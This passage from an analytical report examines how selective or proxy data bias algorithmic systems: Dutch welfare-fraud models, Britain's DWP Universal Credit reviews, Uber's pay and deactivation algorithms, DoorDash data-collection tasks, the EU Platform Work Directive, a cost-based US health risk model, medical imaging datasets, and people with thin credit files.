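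Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50 percent better at finding violations than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 percent of cases, the model would find them in about 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a standard graph of the model's accuracy for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh if the city's figure is right, but about two-thirds of the people the model selected would still have done nothing wrong.

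### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications. It was meant to take over the first screening from staff, who picked out doubtful applications and passed them to investigators. Lighthouse Reports found three aims in the city's internal documents: investigate fewer applicants while rejecting more of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, adds that wrongly paid benefits can leave people in debt, and that investigations are unpleasant for applicants who are entitled to help.

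The model had 15 inputs, drawn from records of an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The inputs did not include gender, ethnicity or any other trait protected by discrimination law, although the designers knew that some might correlate with these traits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

As in Rotterdam, the training data came from past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7 percent of people. The excess mattered here because Amsterdam used a fixed cut-off. Under the same correction, with 7 percent in place of 21, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of about 9 percent. This is only a rough guide, since the share of people who deserved to be flagged may have differed from the 7 percent whom staff flagged.

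The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depend on what one counts:

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
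| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The second measure is also more practical than the third, because a tester can calculate it by re-examining only the flagged applications, while the third also requires knowing the truth about the applications that were not flagged.

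Removing protected traits from the inputs did not make the model neutral. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but differently. They were more likely to needlessly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to needlessly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

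### Reweighting, and the cases it could not supply

Amsterdam then changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the data include 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 deserved investigation, and 100 with a Western one, of whom 40 did. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for Western applicants. After weighting, cases that deserved investigation make up half of each group's total, so the model gains less from using an input that merely indicates nationality.

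These numbers are invented, but the city raised and lowered weights in the same pattern. This worked at first, and Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same share of wrong flags. However, the gap between parents and non-parents grew, as did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. An imperfect model can't satisfy all these definitions at once if the groups really differ in how often they need investigation. But a more accurate model could reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

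The pilot ran in mid-2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the city's register. The model screened every incoming application, and this time flagged applicants faced real investigations. The bias reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. There were more investigations, but they were barely more likely to find something than those under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model picks applications better than staff do.

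A cut-off that was too low would explain the extra investigations, but it doesn't readily explain the reversal. Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the reversal may be partly due to chance, since the pilot lasted only a few months.

The reversal doesn't prove that missing cases were the cause, but reweighting could not have supplied them, because it only changes how much known cases count. If staff investigate 70 of 1,000 applications and find that 40 needed investigating, the city has no results for the other 930. It could let each of the 70 stand for about 14 applications, but it would then estimate that more than half of all applicants need investigating. That estimate isn't justified, because staff picked the 70 for looking suspicious. If staff never investigated some kind of applicant, there is no case to reweight.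 Balancing by nationality doesn't help either, since staff may have chosen whom to investigate differently within each nationality, for reasons that the 15 inputs don't record.

### Checking people at random

The direct remedy for selective labels is to investigate some people whom nobody suspects. If every person has a known chance of a check, and nobody's chance is zero, the results can stand in for the whole population. Let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s chance of a check and let $y_i$ be 1 if the check finds a violation and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of the violation rate in a group of $N_g$ people is

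$$\hat r_g=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Someone who had a 1 in 50 chance of being investigated counts as 50 people. The chances don't have to be equal, so a city could investigate its 500 highest-scoring recipients and a random 2 percent of the rest. The random checks would show how many violations the model misses, and among which recipients. They would also provide training cases from parts of the population that investigators normally ignore. Because the city would set the odds itself, these weights, unlike Amsterdam's, wouldn't depend on a guess about why staff chose someone.

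Rotterdam already had part of the remedy, because it selected some recipients at random for interviews. This is how it knew that about 21 percent had broken a rule. But it mixed these cases in the training data with ones it had selected for other reasons.

Random checks are a burden on the people who get them. At a 21 percent violation rate, 790 of every 1,000 people checked would hand over bank statements, and perhaps let an investigator into their homes, despite having done nothing wrong. If Rotterdam's estimate of its model's accuracy is right, 1,000 random checks would also find about 100 fewer violations than 1,000 checks guided by the model.

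Estimating a small group's violation rate precisely takes many more checks than a random sample would provide. A random sample of 1,000 Rotterdam recipients would include about 70 people under 27, enough to estimate their violation rate to within about 10 percentage points. To get within 3 points, the city would need to check about 700 of them, roughly a third of all its young recipients. The group on which the model has the least data would then be checked most heavily.

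A city could make random checks less burdensome by limiting them to documents and waiving penalties for small mistakes. Amsterdam's re-examination of old applications similarly had no consequences for applicants. Lighter checks would miss more, but some random checking is still reasonable for both fairness and accuracy. It gives everyone the same small chance of being inconvenienced, and without it most of the evidence would continue to come from people whom past investigators distrusted.

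### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

Each year Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) examines random samples of benefit claims to estimate how much it overpays. This sampling covered 91 percent of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) summarizes the latest estimates of overpayments, which total £9.9 billion, or 3.2 percent of benefit spending. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, the rate was 8.5 percent, down from a peak of 14.7 percent in 2021–22. These figures include honest mistakes. The government says it wants to protect public money. DWP also argues, as Amsterdam did, that overpayments can push claimants into debt.

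DWP's main tool is the Targeted Case Review, in which an agent reviews an existing Universal Credit claim. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and their payments may be suspended if they miss the deadline. Until recently, DWP selected most of these claims using simple rules and some at random. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model to select claims, with staff making all decisions on them.

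A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. A minister replied that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. However, an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team.

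It isn't clear how well the existing rules work. According to NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), targeted reviews in 2024–25 found something wrong in 20 percent of claims, while the random sample for the annual statistics found something wrong in 24 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more and the reviews look for larger ones. DWP says targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. The fairest test would compare targeted reviews with the reviews DWP selects at random, since agents follow the same process in both. The success rate has also fallen as the programme has grown, from 32 percent of about 25,000 cases in 2022–23 to 20 percent of 924,000 two years later. One would expect this if agents had reviewed the most suspicious claims first.

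An older DWP model is the best guide to what the new one may do. Since May 2022 DWP has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their money. A flagged request is held until a caseworker has looked at it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that caseworkers receive a mix of high-risk and control-group requests and aren't told the score. This is close to the remedy Rotterdam lacked, because the outcomes of reviews go back into the model and the control group supplies some that don't depend on which requests the model flags.

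The NAO reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, and that the median delay for a legitimate request was one day. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official, put the savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Schofield also wrote that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and could only estimate the 2024–25 total at between zero and £60 million. DWP can therefore use the control group to show that the model beats random selection, but it still doesn't know how much fraud the model misses.

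DWP's 2025 fairness assessment found that the model flagged too many requests from non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over, relative to the amount of fraud that caseworkers confirmed in those groups. In Rotterdam, young people got the higher scores. DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because it requires data on at least 70 percent of the people concerned and too few had answered its optional questionnaire. An internal analysis from February 2024 had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

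The missing data here are claimants' traits, such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. Claimants may have good reasons not to tell a benefits office about these, but without that information no one can check how the model treats them. Checking is necessary even when a model leaves a trait out, because its results can still differ by that trait. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, accepted assurances in August that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model, yet the results had differed by nationality.

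Critics and officials disagree about how much a flag matters when a person makes the final decision. Foxglove, a campaign group that made DWP explain one of its risk-scoring algorithms, conceded in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that the score did not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. But a review can be a burden even if it ends well. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her case can't show how common such harm is, and research on that has barely started. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson describe *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026) as the first empirical study of the scheme. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants; DWP had completed more than 1.1 million reviews by March 2025.

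### Claimants and taxpayers

Taxpayers with complicated affairs, like people on benefits, report their own circumstances and sometimes make mistakes that cost the state money. None of the Dutch or British figures show whether governments score claimants more heavily than these taxpayers. A comparison would require the share of each group that an agency scores and investigates, and the losses that random checks find in each.

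The answer would also depend on what an agency tries to maximize. Suppose one in four checks on claimants finds an error of £200, and one in fifty checks on taxpayers finds an error of £10,000. An agency that wants the highest success rate will check claimants, even though checking a claimant recovers £50 on average and checking a taxpayer recovers £200. DWP judges its reviews mainly by money saved but also tracks the success rate, and Amsterdam wanted a larger share of its investigations to end in rejection. Welfare offices also have a practical reason to build such models early, because they already hold detailed files on their clients. Rotterdam could use 315 pieces of information about each recipient without asking anyone for more.

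## Drivers and couriers recorded by the platforms they work for

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms record their workers in great detail, because the app that offers a job also tracks how the worker does it. The platforms use these records to decide who gets which job, what it pays and who can keep working. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

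### Matching, pay and deactivation

Uber drivers in Britain have a legal right to a copy of their data, which typically arrives as 40 to 45 files (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). The files cover each trip's times and payments, how many of the offered jobs the driver accepted, and how long the driver spent waiting. They also include passengers' ratings and a series of location readings that give the driver's speed.

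Three kinds of model use such records. Platforms rarely publish the exact objectives, so the third column below is partly inference.

| Model | Records it can use | Likely objective | Who benefits directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | Location, waiting, acceptance | Quick pickups, few refusals | Passengers and the platform |
| Pay setting | Trip details, acceptance | Pay that a driver will accept and that leaves a margin | The platform |
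| Deactivation | Ratings, signs of fraud | Less fraud, fewer bad trips | Passengers and the platform |

None of these objectives directly measures how well drivers fare. Uber pays its British drivers from when they accept a job until they drop off the passenger, but not for the time between jobs. Pickups are quickest when many drivers are waiting nearby, so the service can improve while drivers spend more time waiting unpaid.

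The records can also be misleading. Simet and Bacciarelli, who write for Human Rights Watch, describe a 2020 Bologna court ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave couriers less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could hurt their ratings, so acceptance is a poor proxy label for willingness.

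The largest penalty so far was for deactivation, the suspension or closure of a worker's account. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over decisions made between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had dropped these policies years ago and that people now review such decisions.

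In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. A platform learns of such mistakes only if somebody reviews the case, so without reviews its records would make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

### Setting pay driver by driver

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25. Under dynamic pricing, which it introduced in London in early 2023, it calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

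Uber had made a similar change in many American cities in 2022. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that, according to Uber, drivers would see the fare and destination before accepting a trip, and would earn less on long trips but should earn more on short ones. Seeing the fare first benefits drivers, but it also means that Uber can learn from each acceptance or refusal how much that driver will work for.

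A simple model shows how a platform could use this. Let $f$ be the passenger's fare, $w$ the pay offered to driver $i$, and $p_i(w)$ the probability that the driver accepts. A platform that wants the highest expected margin chooses $w$ to maximize

$$(f-w)\,p_i(w)$$

Suppose the fare is £20. Ana never accepts less than £6, and each pound above that raises her chance of accepting by 10 percentage points. Ben needs the work more, so his chance starts rising at £2. The platform earns the most on average by offering Ana £13 and Ben £11. If it had to offer both the same amount, it would offer £12.

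When the platform uses individual records, Ben therefore loses a pound and Ana gains one, while the platform's expected margin from the two offers rises from £12.80 to £13. The platform uses data on both drivers' behaviour to optimize the system for its own benefit.

Uber has not said that it sets pay this way, but in a 2024 call with investors, its chief executive described a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more jobs than those whose pay fell. This can be consistent with the example, in which the more willing driver gets less, because drivers who accept more jobs also spend less time waiting. Their hourly pay could therefore hold up even if each offer were lower.

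### The study of Uber drivers' pay

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers get their data. They pooled the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after.

| Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
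| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. An employment tribunal used the first definition of working time, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2021, but Uber prefers the second.

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of available time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60 percent to 53 percent. On this estimate, about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits and the rest from lower pay while working. Drivers in the study blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits, which would have hurt them under the old pricing too.

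Drivers also fared differently, which the averages don't show. Of the 114 who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings across the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than in the full sample, which can't be right unless these two figures are unadjusted for inflation, unlike those in the table.

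Uber's median share of the fare rose from around 25 percent to 29 percent, according to *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), a University of Oxford press release. The mean stayed at 25 percent, as Uber had claimed, partly because it was pulled down by trips on which Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. On other trips, Uber kept more than half the fare.

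Uber can also earn more even if its mean percentage stays the same, because it now takes a larger percentage of expensive fares than of cheap ones. Suppose it keeps 15 percent of a £10 fare and 35 percent of a £40 fare. The two percentages average 25, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31 percent. Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber keeps per hour of driving passengers, after paying the driver, rose 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. They don't mention adjusting for inflation, which was high in Britain in those years, so the real increase may be considerably smaller.

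In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025), an Uber spokesperson said the company did not recognise the study's figures. The spokesperson said British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that drivers get a weekly breakdown of how the money was split. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people are driving. Uber could answer the study more directly by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers.

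The sample covers 258 of about 100,000 British drivers, all volunteers who had gone to an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers may have had more trouble with the platform than most, and that without a comparison group they can't attribute the fall in pay to dynamic pricing. The evidence that Uber's share now varies widely from trip to trip is much stronger, because that share was fixed under the old system.

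### What drivers could not work out on their own

A driver knows what they earned from a trip but not what the passenger paid. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly statements when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it forbids drivers to ask what passengers paid. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but they still can't see its share for each trip. The average leaves out passenger discounts and some fees, so it doesn't match the study's measure.

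Even the legally requested files had no common identifier linking a trip to its payment, so the researchers had to match the two by time. For the year before dynamic pricing, the field that normally held the passenger's fare contained something else, so they could not calculate Uber's share.

Drivers also can't see what offers other drivers get. Someone who gets fewer offers after refusing two jobs can't tell whether the app is penalizing them or business is slow. One driver described the resulting pressure: "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". The access requests returned data on trips and payments, but not the rule for deciding who gets the next offer.

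Binns and colleagues tried to measure how much drivers could still rely on experience. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They conclude that old knowledge may no longer help drivers. However, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, which makes this conclusion less certain. Changes to the data fields in 2022 may partly explain why the 2022 model failed.

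By 2024, the previous year's trips again predicted pay well, with a score of 0.89. Drivers had to spend years assembling a small part of the pooled data that a platform has automatically.

Courts have given drivers some help. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes a ruling that a company can't use trade secrecy to withhold information that explains an algorithm's decisions. When Uber didn't comply, the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

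In a newer case, an organisation linked to Worker Info Exchange sued Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026, alleging, among other things, that it had unlawfully trained its pay algorithm on drivers' past data. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber rejects the allegations. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers. One of them says in Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that the algorithm learns what each driver will accept: "It knows you need the job." Uber has plenty of data on these drivers, and they object to how it uses that data.

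### Couriers who film their chores

Some platforms now also pay workers to produce data by rating the outputs of AI models or recording physical tasks. In March 2026 the American delivery company DoorDash launched Tasks, an app that pays couriers in some markets to film themselves loading a dishwasher or folding clothes, or to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish. DoorDash has 8 million contractors in the United States, and Uber and the grocery service Instacart have taken similar steps, according to Claims Journal's *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (2026).

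Cyber Daily's *DoorDash wants its delivery staff to train AI by filming videos* (2026) describes a task in which couriers wear a body camera while washing at least five dishes and hold each clean dish in view for a few seconds. Couriers see the pay beforehand, and it depends on the effort and complexity of the task. The Next Web (2026) reports that another job in the app, driving to a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta to close a door that a passenger left open, pays about $11. That figure is a poor guide to the pay for filmed chores, since washing dishes at home involves no travel.

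Consent is more complicated here than for trip records. A courier can agree to a recording of their own hands, but a recorded conversation also includes another speaker, and a camera in a shared kitchen may capture a flatmate or a child. A courier who needs the money may also feel less free to refuse.

A robot that learns from such footage learns which movements tend to follow from what the camera sees. Its examples come from the homes of people who accept the work, and each kind of home counts according to how much footage it supplies:

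$$\text{share}_k=\frac{h_k\,a_k\,v_k}{\sum_j h_j\,a_j\,v_j}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of all homes of kind $k$, $a_k$ is the chance that someone living in one accepts a task, and $v_k$ is the average number of videos made by those who accept. Suppose 40 percent of homes have small kitchens, and people in them are three times as likely to accept as people in other homes. If everyone who accepts makes the same number of videos, small kitchens supply two-thirds of the footage.

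Delivering to a house doesn't add its kitchen to the data, although DoorDash tells prospective customers that its couriers are "already everywhere", including in kitchens and warehouses. People who can't do courier work, for example because of a severe tremor, will also be rare in the footage, though some of them might benefit most from a household robot. The recorded movements are slightly artificial too, because couriers hold up each plate for the camera, which few people normally do.

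This may matter little for some tasks. Plates are similar in rich and poor homes, so a robot might transfer easily between them, but a kitchen adapted for a wheelchair is a harder case. DoorDash offers the footage for training, and a spokesperson said the company and its partners would also use it to evaluate models. If the same group of couriers supplies both the training and the test videos, a high score is no evidence that the robot works in kinds of homes where none of them live.

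### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them, including how those systems judge their performance. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also contest other significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

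The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The directive presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

The information rules could help a driver find out whether refusing jobs leads to fewer offers. They don't require a platform to give weight to raising drivers' income or reducing their waiting time when it optimizes its pay model. The presumption of employment might do more to change that objective, because a platform that owed the minimum wage for waiting time would lose money by keeping too many drivers idle. Britain's experience suggests that this also depends on enforcement, since Uber still doesn't pay drivers in Britain for waiting, despite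 the 2021 judgment. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, so it won't help the drivers in the pay study.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Haász writes that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans by then, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

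Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the upper house of Germany's parliament had urged the government to present one before the deadline. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing protections. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays to a separate directive on whistleblowers.

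## Health and credit models and the people with few records

Rotterdam's welfare recipients and Uber's drivers have many records, but in American health care and consumer lending, people who get less treatment or borrow less have fewer. As a result, a health model may rate a sick person as fairly healthy, and a credit model may return no score.

### A care programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

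The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Insurers record every payment, so that label exists for every insured patient, while nobody keeps a comparable record of how ill people are. Cost served as a proxy label for illness, which seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money.

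The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

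The reason was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them.

A simplified version shows how this distorts the score. Suppose cost is illness multiplied by $a_g$, the amount of care that group $g$ gets for each unit of illness. Then

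$$\text{illness at a given cost}=\frac{\text{cost}}{a_g}$$

If one group gets 80 percent as much care as another for the same illness, its members are 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as ill at any given cost. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore give them the same score as healthier people in the other group.

### Why the model looked accurate

Judged by cost, the model treated the two groups almost alike. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Statisticians call a score *calibrated* across groups if the same score goes with the same average outcome in each. With $R$ for the score, $C$ for cost and $H$ for the number of illnesses, the study found

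$$E[C\mid R,\text{Black}]\approx E[C\mid R,\text{White}]\quad\text{but}\quad E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]>E[H\mid R,\text{White}]$$

A test against cost data can check only how well an algorithm predicts cost, not how well it predicts health needs. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. Adding Black patients to the training data would not have helped either.

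To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
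| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Patients in that group then accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total cost, so which model is the most accurate depends on which of the two is measured.

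The paper's abstract gives a much larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, which comes from a simulation. The researchers kept replacing a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The result measures the gap in the original scores, and none of the retrained models came close to producing a change that large. None of these figures describe real enrolment, which also depended on doctors, but the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Among patients who actually joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores.

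The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84 percent.

That large improvement needed no new patients and no new kind of model. But the illness label has a milder version of the same weakness, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. Someone who avoids doctors or can't get to one will look healthier than they are under either label, and an uninsured person has no claims for such a model to score.

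### Where medical images come from

Models that diagnose from scans and photographs depend on hospitals that collect and share images. Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) describes a survey by Stanford researchers of five years of studies that trained such models on US patients. Among studies with a known location, 71 percent used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60 percent used patients only from those three states. Thirty-four states contributed no patients.

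That count covered only 56 studies, according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. The paper describes an exception, a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain that was tested on scans from 44 states. Rural patients still get little attention. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a 2025 review, covers just 14 papers on predictive models.

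*A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 sets of eye images that anyone could download. Europe supplied 34 of them, Asia 25, North America 16 and sub-Saharan Africa one. Three datasets held more than half of the 507,724 images, so the images were even less varied than these counts suggest.

More recent counts show broader but still uneven coverage. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found that researchers had tested eye-imaging products sold in Europe, Australia and the United States on 192 datasets from 31 countries. A quarter of the datasets came from low- and middle-income countries. China and India, which the World Bank includes in that group, supplied 27 and 15, so the group's other countries probably supplied only about six. For abdominal CT scans, *State of abdominal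 CT datasets* (2026) found that about 75 percent of public datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

Data availability also affects which diseases researchers build models for. Several countries screen people with diabetes for eye damage, which produces large collections of images. Of the 94 datasets in the 2020 review, 35 covered diabetic eye disease and only four covered cataracts. Balancing the diabetes data by country would not close that gap. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) notes that cataracts are the leading cause of blindness worldwide but still get much less attention from researchers.

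*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether geography affects accuracy. It reviewed 171 studies of models approved for medical use or already deployed. High- and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1 percent of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. Where the models were developed, they were right 82.9 percent of the time and clinicians 77.3 percent. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1 percent of the time and clinicians 76.3 percent, though that gap between models and clinicians could easily be due to chance.

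The review therefore suggests that models may still be useful where specialists are scarce. That's plausible, but the evidence for the poorest countries in the sample is thin. In these lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7 percent and clinicians 82.2 percent. The review reports no significant difference, but those countries supplied only about eight patient groups, too few to rule out that the models perform much worse than clinicians. The literature search also ended in January 2024, so the review doesn't cover newer models.

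UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025) argues that nobody should expect health tools to work well for groups that are grossly under-represented in the training data. Alloula and colleagues' chest X-ray results for older patients show that this is too strong as a general rule. The centre's more modest suggestion, using the make-up of the training data to decide which tools to test first, holds up better.

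Medical datasets and regulatory files often leave out patients' demographics. Khan and colleagues found that 74 percent of the eye datasets gave no information about patients' age, sex or ethnicity. In the 2025 review of eye products, 21 percent of datasets included ethnicity. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) reports that only 3.6 percent of the regulatory files for AI medical devices in the United States disclose race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1 percent give any socioeconomic information.

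### People without a credit score

A patient who has a scan gives the model at least one piece of data, but in consumer credit, some people have no usable record at all.

American lenders report loans and repayments to credit bureaus, companies that keep a file on each borrower. A scoring model turns the file into a score that predicts whether the person will fall behind on payments. Lenders rely heavily on this score, and so do many landlords, insurers and employers. A *thin file* has few accounts or a short history. Some thin files produce a less reliable score, and others contain too little information for the model to use.

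The latest official estimate, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), is for December 2020. About 7 million adults had no credit record, and roughly 25 million had a record but no score. Together, the two groups made up 12.5 percent of adults.

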